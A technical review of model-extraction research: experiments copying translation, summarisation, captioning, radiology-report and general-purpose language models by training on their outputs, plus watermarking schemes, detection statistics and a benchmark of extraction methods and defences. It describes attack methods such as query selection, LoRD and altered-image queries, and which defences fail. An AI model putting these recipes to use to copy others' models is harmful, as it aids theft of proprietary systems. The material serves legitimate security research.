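Their method was to take German sentences from the copier's own field, send them to a service and train only on the replies. They tried this with legal texts and translations of the Koran, using about 2 million and 579,000 sentences. To combine two services, they put both sets of replies in the training data, so that each German sentence appeared with two English translations. With K victims, the copy minimises its average loss over all of them:

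(1/K) Σ L(copy's output, victim k's output)

The copies of the commercial services started from the pretrained model mBART. BLEU here is against human translations.

| Text | Victim | Victim's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Google | 30.43 | 31.99 | $6,822 |
| Law | Bing | 34.22 | 35.45 | $3,396 |
| Law | Google and Bing | – | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | Google | 14.31 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
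| Koran | Bing | 13.24 | 13.71 | $590 |
| Koran | Google and Bing | – | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Every copy of a single service translated better than the service it copied. On legal text, combining the services produced a worse translator than copying Bing alone, probably because Google's translations scored almost four points lower than Bing's. On the Koran, where the services were closer in quality, the combined copy beat both single copies.

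The gains on legal text look reliable. Each copy's score is an average over five training runs, and the runs differed very little. The gains of 0.32 and 0.47 from copying one service on text from the Koran are less certain, because the test set had only 1,000 sentences.

Xu and colleagues ran the same experiment on their own victims, trained on general text. The copies were ordinary Transformers without pretraining. On legal text, they beat their victims by 0.49 and 1.15 points. On the Koran, one beat its victim by 0.22 points and the other fell short by 0.03, although the paper describes all its copies as better than their victims. Combining the two victims gave the best copy on both kinds of text, which scored 25.74 on legal text and 10.48 on the Koran.

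Human translations would have produced much larger gains than these. A Transformer trained on human translations from the matching field scored 38.52 on law and 19.49 on the Koran. Copying is attractive because it is cheaper. Xu and colleagues estimated that hiring people to translate the legal sentences would cost $1.6 million.

Combining victims also helped when each one was weak. The researchers split the general training data into quarters and trained a victim on each. These victims scored between 20.68 and 21.01 on legal text. Copies of single victims scored 21.67 to 22.60, and a copy of all four scored 22.97, nearly matching a victim trained on all the data (23.33). However, much of the improvement came from copying just one victim.

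### How can a copy be better than its teacher?

Xu and colleagues connect their results to a theorem about moving a model from one kind of text to another. In simplified form:

copy's error on the new text ≤ victim's error on its own kind of text + 2d + disagreement between copy and victim

Here d measures how different the two kinds of text are. The copier can't change the first two terms, so training the copy to agree with the victim lowers the limit on its error.

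This explains why imitation gives a usable translator, but not why the copy outperforms the victim. A perfect copy would have the lowest limit but only equal the victim, so the improvement must come from differences between the two.

One likely reason is that a copy learns the victim's regular patterns more easily than its occasional errors. If a service translates a legal term correctly in nine sentences and wrongly in the tenth, a copy trained on all ten may get it right every time. Dankers and Raunak found something similar when they distilled translation models. Where the human translations in the training data were poor, students translated better than their teachers, according to an automatic quality score that needs no reference translation. Models of the students' size trained on the human translations also scored higher than the teachers there, but by less. Some of the benefit therefore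 comes from the smaller model failing to learn bad examples, and some from the teacher having already replaced them with better translations.

mBART's pretraining may also have helped in the commercial tests, since Xu and colleagues found in early trials that mBART worked better than an ordinary Transformer for copying these services. They report no score against the victims' outputs, so we know the copies differed from their victims but not by how much.

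### Later results

Zouhar (2024), in *Stolen Subwords*, tested whether a copier needs the victim's list of tokens. The victim was the winner of the 2019 WMT competition for translation between English and German, and the copier could send it 10 million sentences. Copies with the victim's token list averaged 35.09 BLEU, and copies with other lists averaged 34.92 to 35.11. A list built from the copier's own text overlapped only 56% with the victim's, but this hardly affected accuracy.

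Zouhar also compared the victim's translations with human ones as training material. Models trained on human translations averaged 35.54 BLEU, and those trained on the victim's averaged 35.47. On patents, the victim's translations were slightly better. A copier with enough sentences from the right field would therefore have lost almost no accuracy by using this victim instead of human translators. Zouhar measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the token list affects fidelity.

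Dankers and Raunak measured how often their distilled students produced exactly the same translation as the teacher, which is a stricter test of likeness than comparing BLEU scores. For English to German, the student scored 32.49 BLEU, 98% of the teacher's 33.11, while a model of the same size trained on human translations scored 30.15. But the student's translations exactly matched the teacher's for only 33% of the sentences it had trained on. The average across five language directions was 35%. Many of the other translations may have differed by only a word or two, and there is no figure for how often an independent model would match the teacher.

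Developers now also use general language models as translation teachers. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google trained an open translation model partly on the output of its Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to 10,000 examples for each language pair. Gemini generated 128 translations of each source sentence, and Google used an automatic quality score to select the best. This is a sensible way to train a good translator but a poor way to make a faithful copy, because the selected translations don't represent Gemini's usual output.

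## How closely have summarisation and captioning systems been copied?

Researchers have published far fewer copying experiments on summarisers and captioners than on translators. The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues discusses attacks on image classifiers, image-to-image systems and text-to-image generators, but none on captioners. Most of the available scores come from studies of watermarks, patterns that a service hides in its output to later recognise a model trained on that output. The researchers made copies to test whether the watermark carried over, and also reported how well the copies did the task.

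### One method for three tasks

In 2021, He and colleagues used the same method to copy a translation model, a summarisation model and a captioning model. They trained the victim models on 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs from WMT 2014, 287,000 news articles with summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and 567,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They then trained copies of the same design on the victims' outputs for the same inputs. The copies trained without a watermark scored the 30.3 BLEU, 35.0 ROUGE-L and 19.5 SPICE quoted earlier.

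These scores compare the copies' outputs with human references. Neither the results nor the appendix gives the victims' own scores, so we can't tell what share of its victim's accuracy each copy reached. The paper also doesn't compare the copies' outputs with the victims' outputs, so the copies' fidelity is unknown.

The conditions also favoured the copier, who had the victims' training inputs. In the captioning test, both models received image features already computed by another network, so the copy did not have to learn how to extract them from the images. To isolate the effect of the watermark, He and colleagues deliberately kept the data the same. With only 200 test items per task, the BLEU score of 30.3 could easily be off by two points.

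In *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, Zhao, Wang and Li (2023) copied a German–English translator and a model that writes the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The translator scored 30.8 BLEU and its copies 30.6. The story model scored 16.5 ROUGE-L and its copies 16.1, or 98% of the victim's score. Both ROUGE-L scores are low, probably because many different endings would suit the same story.

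In *CATER*, He and colleagues tested how much the copier's own network matters. Some of the victim models were ordinary Transformers, and others were pretrained models, with BART used for summarisation and its multilingual version, mBART, for translation.

| Victim | Copy | Translation (BLEU) | Summarisation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 30.8 | 31.2 |
| BART or mBART | Transformer | 32.7 | 32.8 |
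| BART or mBART | Convolutional network | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| BART or mBART | BART or mBART | 34.9 | 38.1 |

For summarisation, learning from a better victim raised the Transformer's score by 1.6 points, and starting from BART added another 5.3. BART would probably also have summarised well after training on human summaries, so its high score is weak evidence of what it learned from the victim.

### How a service marks its words

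The 2021 watermark works by changing the victim's choice of words:

1. The owner takes adjectives that are common in the training data and looks up rarely used synonyms for each in WordNet.
2. A secret rule picks one word from each group of synonyms. It may pick the original adjective.
3. Whenever the victim's reply contains a word from a group, the service replaces it with the chosen word.

For example, the service might change every "great" to "outstanding". A copy trained on the replies learns to prefer "outstanding" too. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it some inputs and calculates the hit ratio:

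hit ratio = marked words in the output / all words in the output that belong to a group

Suppose the suspect's output contains "great" three times and "outstanding" 17 times. The hit ratio is 17/20 = 0.85.

The owner then needs to know how likely an innocent model is to get this result. He and colleagues assume that an innocent model picks each word in a group equally often, so with two options each choice has a probability of 1/2 of being a hit. If X is the number of hits in n choices and k is the observed number, the p-value is

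2 × min(Pr(X ≥ k), Pr(X ≤ k))

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 choices, and 1,351 of them (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) have at least 17 hits. The probability of 17 or more hits is therefore 0.0013, and doubling it gives a p-value of about 0.003. With three options per group, the probability of each hit is 1/3, and 17 hits in 20 would have a p-value of about 0.000006.

The assumption of equal choice is doubtful for any single word, since people write "new" far more often than "novel". A model that isn't a copy might produce only three marked words in 20, and because the test is two-sided, its p-value would also be 0.003. He and colleagues guard against this by first checking that the hit ratio is above a threshold. But if the secret rule kept many common words, a model that isn't a copy could have a high hit ratio too. In their experiments, the models without a watermark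 had hit ratios close to the expected value and p-values above 0.1, so the assumption was good enough for those word lists.

### What the watermark cost

He and colleagues also tested a second watermark, which fixes either the British or the American spelling of each chosen word. The table shows the copies' scores with each watermark. The synonym version has three options per group.

| Task | Metric | No watermark | Synonyms | Spelling |
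|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | BLEU | 30.3 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 35.0 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Summarisation | BERTScore | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Captioning | SPICE | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Captioning | BERTScore | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.2 |

Both watermarks appeared in the copies' outputs. The synonym watermark had a hit ratio of 0.92 for translation, 0.91 for summarisation and 1.00 for captioning, with all p-values below 10⁻⁸. The spelling watermark had a hit ratio of 1.00 for every task.

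The largest loss was 0.5 BLEU, from a watermark that changes only spelling. BERTScore didn't change. SPICE accepts WordNet synonyms, so the synonym watermark should hardly change its score. With so few test items, any of these small differences could be due to chance.

Automatic scores make the synonym watermark look more harmless than it is. One copy wrote in a summary that there can be "a outstanding deal of individual variability" among athletes. Another, translating a sentence about a historically high gap between two returns, called the gap "historically eminent". Customers would notice such phrases, but the scores barely change because the affected words are rare, at about four per thousand in the *CATER* experiments. A similar habit that the victim had acquired naturally would affect the scores just as little, so they are poor evidence that a copy shares the victim's habits.

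### Watermarks that are harder to notice

The 2021 watermark makes some words unusually common and others unusually rare, so a copier could notice it by comparing the replies with ordinary text. *CATER* avoids this by making the choice of word depend on the surrounding grammar. Suppose a victim writes "area" and "region" equally often, and half of these uses follow a determiner such as "the". The victim could always write "area" after a determiner and "region" elsewhere. Each word would be as common as before, but anyone who knew the rule could predict which one would appear.

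To choose its rules, *CATER* minimises

D(P̂(w), P(w)) − α × average of D(P̂(w | c), P(w | c))

P(w) is how often the victim normally uses word w, and P(w | c) is how often it uses w in grammatical context c. P̂ stands for the same frequencies with the watermark, D measures the difference between two sets of frequencies, and α is a small constant. The first term keeps overall word frequencies close to normal, and the second rewards large changes within each context.

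When victim and copy were both ordinary Transformers, the copies had p-values below 10⁻⁷ for translation and summarisation. *CATER* estimates an innocent model's hit rate from the victim's training data instead of assuming equal choice. He and colleagues still warn that an owner could use the method to sue innocent services. To protect such services, they suggest that judges require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. That threshold would apparently miss some of their own copies, since the paper gives p-values for the copies of BART only as below 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³, depending on the copy's design.

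GINSEW, the watermark that Zhao, Wang and Li proposed, changes the victim's probabilities before it picks a token. The owner splits the vocabulary at random into two halves and uses a secret key to turn each input into a number g between 0 and 1. If Q is the total probability of the tokens in the first half, the service changes it to

(Q + ε(1 + cos(f × g))) / (1 + 2ε)

where f sets the frequency of the wave and ε its strength. Zhao, Wang and Li used ε = 0.2. A Q of 0.5 then rises to 0.64 at the top of the wave and falls to 0.36 at the bottom. Across many inputs, the first half's probability goes up and down with g, and a copy trained on the output learns to do the same.

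The owner checks a suspect model by measuring the strength of the wave in its probabilities relative to background noise. In one test, this ratio was over 20 for a copy and close to 0 for a model trained on human translations. The main version of the test requires the suspect's probabilities, which a rival would be unlikely to hand over without a court order. A version that used only sampled text gave a ratio of 8.35, above the threshold of 5. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) extended watermarking to large language models by instructing the victim model to choose distinctive words itself.

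### What does a watermark prove?

A watermark in a suspect model's output is evidence that its developer trained it on the victim's output, but the two models may still behave quite differently. He et al. could detect their watermark even when only 10% of a copy's training translations came from the victim and the rest from people. Such a model would learn mostly from the human translations.

The watermark is also easier for a copy to learn than most of the victim's other patterns, because the owner made it perfectly regular. A copy that always writes "outstanding" has probably learned some of the victim's other regular word choices, but the watermark doesn't show whether it makes the same rare mistakes or responds the same way to unusual inputs.

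The GINSEW experiments show that a watermark can reveal copying that a comparison of accuracy would miss. For each victim model, Zhao, Wang and Li trained 20 copies, as well as 30 independent models that learned from human-written text. They ranked all 50 by the strength of the watermark signal, and every copy ranked above every independent model. Yet the independent translation model that they describe in detail was about as accurate as the copy they compared it with.

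A model without a detectable watermark may still be a copy. Small copies of a translator scored 33.2 BLEU, 96% of the original's 34.6, but the watermark, a hidden wave pattern, was often too weak to identify them. Their average precision in the ranking was 64 out of 100, where 100 means that every copy ranks above every independent model. The researchers suggest that these copies had too few parameters to learn the pattern.

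### Copying a model that reads chest X-rays

Shen and colleagues tried to copy CheXagent without using any medical images. CheXagent is a model of about eight billion parameters that generates reports on chest X-rays. Its reports on everyday pictures were repetitive and seldom mentioned disease, so the researchers altered the pictures to get more varied reports. For an altered picture of a mushroom, CheXagent generated a report of an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The researchers trained the copies on these reports, using 1,500 queries in all.

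One copy started from IDEFICS, a general nine-billion-parameter model for images and text. The other had the same design as CheXagent. Shen and colleagues tested both on 590 X-rays from the IU X-Ray collection and scored the copies' reports against radiologists' reports. They used ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a RadGraph score, which compares the medical findings in two reports. Each number in brackets is the copy's score divided by the victim's.

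| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 32.2 | 58.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before copying | 14.1 (0.44) | 11.2 (0.19) | 0.3 (0.01) |
| IDEFICS, ordinary pictures | 22.9 (0.71) | 48.1 (0.82) | 14.0 (0.54) |
| IDEFICS, altered pictures | 29.8 (0.93) | 52.9 (0.90) | 19.4 (0.74) |
| CheXagent design before copying | 6.6 (0.20) | 0.0 (0.00) | 0.5 (0.02) |
| CheXagent design, ordinary pictures | 26.1 (0.81) | 48.3 (0.82) | 22.0 (0.84) |
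| CheXagent design, altered pictures | 26.6 (0.83) | 52.5 (0.89) | 25.8 (0.99) |

Copying clearly helped, since both models were almost useless at this task beforehand. But the ratios measure accuracy, not fidelity, because every score compares the output with a radiologist's report. Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge pairs of reports, but each pair came from two different copies, so this test did not measure fidelity either.

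The 0.99 needs particular caution. The copier in this study is supposed to know nothing about the victim's internal workings, but the second copy was a version of CheXagent itself, with the medically trained language component replaced by a general one. The part that reads images apparently still came from the victim. The IDEFICS copy is therefore better evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

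Shen and colleagues also tried real X-rays as queries, expecting them to produce the best possible copy. That copy had a ROUGE-L score of 13.8, compared with 27.6 for one made with everyday pictures under the same settings. They think their alterations spoiled the X-rays. The comparison does not include unaltered X-rays, so we don't know how well a copier with access to real medical images would do.

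### What RadGraph measures

For *RadGraph* (2021), Jain, Agrawal and colleagues had radiologists annotate 500 chest X-ray reports, then trained a program to do the same. The program marks body parts and observations such as "effusion" (fluid around the lung), and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. It also records when one term modifies another, when an observation is located at a body part, and when one observation suggests another.

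*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes a common way to turn these annotations into a score. The program annotates both reports and counts the entities that match in wording and label. It calculates an F-score from this count, does the same for relations, and averages the two scores.

Suppose a radiologist writes "There is a small left effusion. No pneumothorax." A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The program should find four entities: "small", "left", "effusion" (present) and "pneumothorax" (absent). It should also find two relations, because "small" modifies "effusion" and the effusion is located at "left". Three invented candidates would score as follows:

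| Candidate | ROUGE-L | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small right effusion. No pneumothorax. | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| There is no effusion. No pneumothorax. | 71.4 | 16.7 |
| Small left effusion, pneumothorax absent. | 61.5 | 100 |

The third candidate is the only correct one, yet it has the lowest ROUGE-L score. The second denies the effusion, but the word "effusion" still counts towards its score. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) points out that RadGraph can penalise such contradictions because the label is part of the match.

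They also show that a RadGraph score depends on which formula is used. One model's reports scored 37.1 when only entities were counted, 34.7 when entities had to match on whether they had a relation, and 23.5 when the relations themselves had to match. As with BLEU, RadGraph scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

### Why the two measures disagree

Radiology reports contain many stock phrases about clear lungs and normal hearts. A copy that has learned these phrases can get a high ROUGE-L score while missing or inventing findings. This may explain why the IDEFICS copy reached 0.93 of the victim's ROUGE-L score on IU X-Ray but only 0.74 of its RadGraph score. The copy with CheXagent's design reached only 0.83 of the victim's ROUGE-L score but 0.99 of its RadGraph score. It may have named more of the right findings but worded them differently from the radiologists,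 which would fit with the fact that it kept the victim's image reader.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions within one design. When Shen and colleagues altered the pictures less, the IDEFICS copy's ROUGE-L ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.86, while its RadGraph ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.85. A researcher who tuned the method for ROUGE-L would have chosen the copy whose findings were less accurate.

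The results also depend on the test set. On MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection that was part of the victim's training data, the copy with CheXagent's design beat the IDEFICS copy on both measures, with ratios of 0.93 against 0.88 for ROUGE-L and 0.90 against 0.75 for RadGraph. It also had the higher RadGraph ratio on the smaller set of X-rays, but there the IDEFICS copy had the higher ROUGE-L ratio.

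Delbrouck and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a report-writing model to increase its RadGraph score. The score for entities rose from 23.0 to 37.1, but ROUGE-L rose only from 25.3 to 26.5. A separate measure based on five common conditions also rose, from 44.8 to 62.2, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to raise its RadGraph score. The findings probably did become more accurate, even though ROUGE-L barely changed.

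Results for a second victim, Med-Flamingo, show that a high ROUGE-L ratio does not necessarily mean a faithful copy. Before any copying, IDEFICS already had 1.14 times this victim's ROUGE-L score, and copying raised the ratio to 1.34. The RadGraph ratio rose from 0.26 to only 0.44. The victim itself scored only 2.7 out of 100 on RadGraph, so it had little medical skill to copy.

RadGraph matches entities by their wording, so "cardiomegaly" in one report would not match "enlarged heart" in another. It also makes mistakes, with an F-score for relations of 0.82 on reports from the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.73 on reports from another. Some of those reports were hard even for people, since two radiologists' annotations of the second hospital's reports agreed only to about 0.75.

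Studies disagree about how well RadGraph tracks radiologists' judgements. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, calls it the best single measure. But when *RadEval* (2025) pooled all the reports in its test, neither RadGraph nor ROUGE correlated significantly with the number of clinically significant errors. GREEN, which uses a language model to count such errors, was the most reliable measure. According to *RadMatch* (2026), measures that use a language model to judge factual correctness now agree best with radiologists. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) objects to any single score, because a dangerous error and a harmless change of wording can lower it by the same amount.

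Shen and colleagues could also have used RadGraph to measure fidelity, by putting the victim's reports in place of the radiologists' as the references.

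## Can general-purpose language models be copied the same way?

The translation, summarisation and report-writing models in the earlier experiments each did one task. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do all of these tasks and also write code, answer factual questions and hold conversations. Someone copying it may want one of these skills or all of them. Copying all of them is much harder, because the queries have to cover everything the victim model can do, and the copy also has to match the victim on inputs that the queries did not include.

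Wallace and colleagues trained their translators from scratch, so the copies learned translation from the victims' output. But people who copy general-purpose models usually start from an open model that already writes fluently and knows a great deal, so a high score for the finished copy is weak evidence of copying unless we know how the starting model scored.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of copying. To copy ChatGPT broadly, they collected public data consisting of about 50,000 conversations that users had shared, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chat bots. To copy a single skill, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. They then trained open models with 1.5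 to 13 billion parameters on this data.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests with known right answers gave a very different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions for two sizes of LLaMA, an open model from Meta:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
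|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Copying it broadly made both models worse at recalling facts, while copying the one skill closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Results on a general knowledge exam and a programming test were similar to those in the second row. Adding more imitation data did not improve results and sometimes made them worse, but starting from a larger model helped.

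Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the raters had been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on the most data. ChatGPT, answering a second time, used a list 83% of the time. The score for words shared with ChatGPT's answer rose from 19.5 to 42.5, compared with 49.2 for ChatGPT's second answer. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy both explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the copy's was wrong throughout.

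So a copy can produce text that resembles its victim's quite closely and still be much worse at the task. It is less clear how much of the resemblance came from copying ChatGPT in particular. LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions, so training it on well-organised answers from any source would have made its text more like ChatGPT's. A model trained on human-written answers would have shown how large this effect was, but the comparison did not include one.

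### What has changed since 2023?

The pessimistic conclusion depended on the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues expected that a group with an equally capable starting model could easily copy another model's style, but that closing the gap by imitation alone would take an enormous and far more varied set of answers. Copiers now have much better open models to start from. The US government alleges that some companies have collected billions of tokens of victims' output, compared with at most 150 million in the 2023 experiments.

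A model's written reasoning may now be the most valuable text for training a copy. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and services often show customers only a summary of it. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI trained students from the same starting model, some on a strong OpenAI model's full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The students trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The experiment measured how well the students did the tasks, so it doesn't show whether they also behaved more like their teacher.

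A weak starting model is still an obstacle. Liang and colleagues trained seven open models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters to copy a victim's translations into English. Larger models made steadily better copies when translating from German. Size made little difference below 30 billion parameters when translating from Russian, and even the largest model did worse from Russian than a 1.3-billion-parameter model did from German. The researchers suggest that a model needs to have seen Russian text before it can learn to translate Russian from a victim.

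### LoRD and its results

Liang and colleagues' main experiments used a method called Locality Reinforced Distillation, or LoRD. As described earlier, the copy writes two answers to each query, and the method treats one of them as better. Call the better answer y⁺, the other y⁻ and the victim's answer v. For each query, the loss is

σ( ln[P(y⁻) / P(y⁺)] + clip(ln[P(y⁻) / P(v)]) )

P is the probability that the copy gives to an answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and clip keeps the second term within fixed limits. The first term rewards the copy for giving its better answer a higher probability than its worse one, and the second rewards it for giving the victim's answer a higher probability than that same worse one.

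Suppose the copy gives y⁺ a probability of 0.02, y⁻ 0.01 and v 0.005. The two terms are −0.69 and 0.69, so they cancel and the loss is 0.5. If training raises the probability of v to 0.02, both terms are −0.69 and the loss falls to 0.2. Without the second term, the copy would mostly learn from its own preferences, and training did not converge in a test that left the term out.

The victim in the main experiments was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and the copies started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Liang and colleagues used 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for each summarisation task. The scores below compare each model's output with human references, and the copies' scores are averages over five training runs.

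| Task | Metric | Victim | Starting model | Copy, plain training | Copy, LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | BLEU | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German to English | BLEU | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | BLEU | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Summaries of online posts | ROUGE-L | 18.4 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Summaries of news articles | ROUGE-L | 28.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
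| Summaries of chats | ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 | 30.2 |

In translation, Llama 3 scored about a third as high as the victim before copying and about four fifths as high after copying with LoRD. Sixteen sentences cannot teach a model Czech, so Llama 3 must already have known most of what it needed. The copying probably taught it the expected form of an answer, such as giving the translation and then stopping.

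The other tasks support this explanation. When the starting model summarised news articles, its ROUGE-L recall was 79.1 and its precision was 10.9, a sign that it wrote far too much. In a task that turns questions into database queries, LoRD raised precision from 22.6 to 57.7 while recall fell from 66.4 to 56.3, apparently because the copy had learned to leave things out. It did not learn this on news articles, where its summaries stayed almost as overlong as before.

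LoRD's advantage over plain training is modest. It scored 0.4 BLEU higher for Czech and 0.6 higher for German, but the scores from plain training varied by about a point between runs. Its 2.3-point lead for Finnish is more convincing. Plain training scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L for all three sets of summaries, and Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference between the methods in summarisation.

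They also tried a more obvious form of feedback, asking the victim which of the copy's two translations was better. This worked worse than LoRD, and with 256 queries the copy's translations became nearly useless. The victim was also biased toward the second translation, picking the first in only 84 of 255 cases even though the order was random.

### Did LoRD make the copy more faithful?

Liang and colleagues define fidelity as the copy's score against the references divided by the victim's, which this report calls relative task accuracy. On the news summaries, Llama 3 had a raw BERTScore of 84.2 before copying and 84.3 after LoRD, while the victim had 87.1. The copy had learned almost nothing, yet its ratio was 0.97, the same as before copying.

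A smaller test in the same paper did compare the models directly. GPT-3.5-turbo's API reported the probabilities of up to five candidates for each token, so the researchers could compare them with the copy's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the candidates. These are the results on inputs that the copies had not trained on:

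| Model | Divergence from victim | Rank correlation with victim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.471 | 0.68 |
| Copy, plain training | 0.032 | 0.27 |
| Copy, LoRD | 0.033 | 0.64 |

Both methods brought the copy's probabilities much closer to the victim's. Neither improved the ranking of candidate tokens, and plain training made it considerably worse. This is unsurprising because the victim's text does not show which token ranked second.

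### Six methods with the same victim

LoRD's results are hard to compare with those of other methods, because each study chose its own victim, starting model and number of queries. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark that holds these fixed. The victim was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and every copy started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both are Meta models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Each method could make up to 1,000 queries.

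Four of the methods took their queries from a shared pool, 80% of which were prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. These methods were plain sequence-level training, LoRD, SODA (which uses preference pairs) and GAD, the discriminator method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The other two methods constructed their own queries. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into templates, then trained the copy only on the answer extracted from each reply, without the surrounding explanation. QEDKS started with three questions and generated the other 997 from templates and from follow-ups to the victim's replies.

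Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, fidelity and repetition. Accuracy is the average score over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Fidelity is the rescaled BERTScore between the copy's and the victim's replies to 3,000 new prompts. Repetition is the share of four-token runs in a reply that duplicate another run in the same reply.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
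|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |

The copies made by plain training and Model Leeching were equally accurate, but the Model Leeching copy's fidelity was close to 0, the score unrelated sentences would get. Their fidelity differed because they trained on different data. A copy that answers a question in one word may be right without resembling a victim that answers with three paragraphs of explanation.

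The way Liu and colleagues scored accuracy also made it easy for accuracy and fidelity to split in this way, because their accuracy scores mostly measure what the copy can recognise, while fidelity depends on how it writes. In five of the six tests, the researchers gave the copy a question and several possible answers, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Only the mathematics test required the copy to write.

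Scores also differ widely between skills, which the average does not show. The GAD copy had the highest mathematics score of any copy (86.05%) but the lowest score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam (35.10%). Model Leeching had the highest MMLU score (63.35%) and the lowest mathematics score (77.48%).

### How did the copy score before training?

The benchmark gives no accuracy or fidelity score for Llama 3.1 before copying, so it does not directly show whether any method improved the model. But Liu and colleagues also ran four of the methods with 100 and 10,000 queries, and the results at 100 queries give a good idea of how Llama 3.1 scored before copying.

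| Method | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.70 | 61.10 | 60.54 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 | 61.05 | 56.30 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 | 59.10 | 57.69 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.86 | 61.12 | 61.44 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |

Plain training updated the copy's weights once for every 32 examples and went through the examples once. With 100 queries, that is three or four small updates, so the copy must have been almost identical to the starting model. Yet its fidelity was 0.343, slightly higher than after 1,000 queries. Llama 3.1 probably already resembled the victim, a larger model from the same family, about this much before it was trained on any of the victim's replies. If so, none of the six methods made the copy noticeably more faithful, and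 some made it much less faithful.

In a second set of experiments, which tested defences, Liu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters as the victim. The copies started from a 7-billion-parameter version without instruction training. After plain training on 1,000 queries, the copy's fidelity was −0.019. Since the method and budget were the same as in the first experiment, this is further evidence that the 0.337 measured there probably came more from the starting model than from copying.

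More queries did not help much either. For plain training and SODA, fidelity fell by more than half when queries increased from 1,000 to 10,000, while accuracy barely changed. The copies' repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46 with plain training and 0.41 with SODA, which suggests that they were getting stuck on phrases. Wallace and colleagues got faithful translators with millions of queries, so more queries do not always make copies less faithful. Something in this training procedure probably went wrong at the larger scale.

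Small differences in the benchmark don't mean much. The same plain set-up appears to have been used again as a baseline in another test, where its accuracy was 58.29% instead of 61.10% and its fidelity was 0.374 instead of 0.337. The methods also differed in training as well as in their queries. Model Leeching and QEDKS adjusted the copy in steps ten times as large as plain training did and went through the data twice, which may account for some of the gap.

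### Ten defences

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences of four types on the Qwen models, mainly against plain training, SODA and QEDKS.

Three defences try to detect copying from the queries customers send. Two of them flagged all of QEDKS's traffic but hardly any of the plain method's. The third failed to detect either method and also flagged one of the four batches of innocent traffic.

Three more defences alter the victim's replies to make them worse training material, with uneven results, as described earlier. The largest effect was that of a defence called ADS on the QEDKS method, where it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% and fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. No other combination of defence and method changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points.

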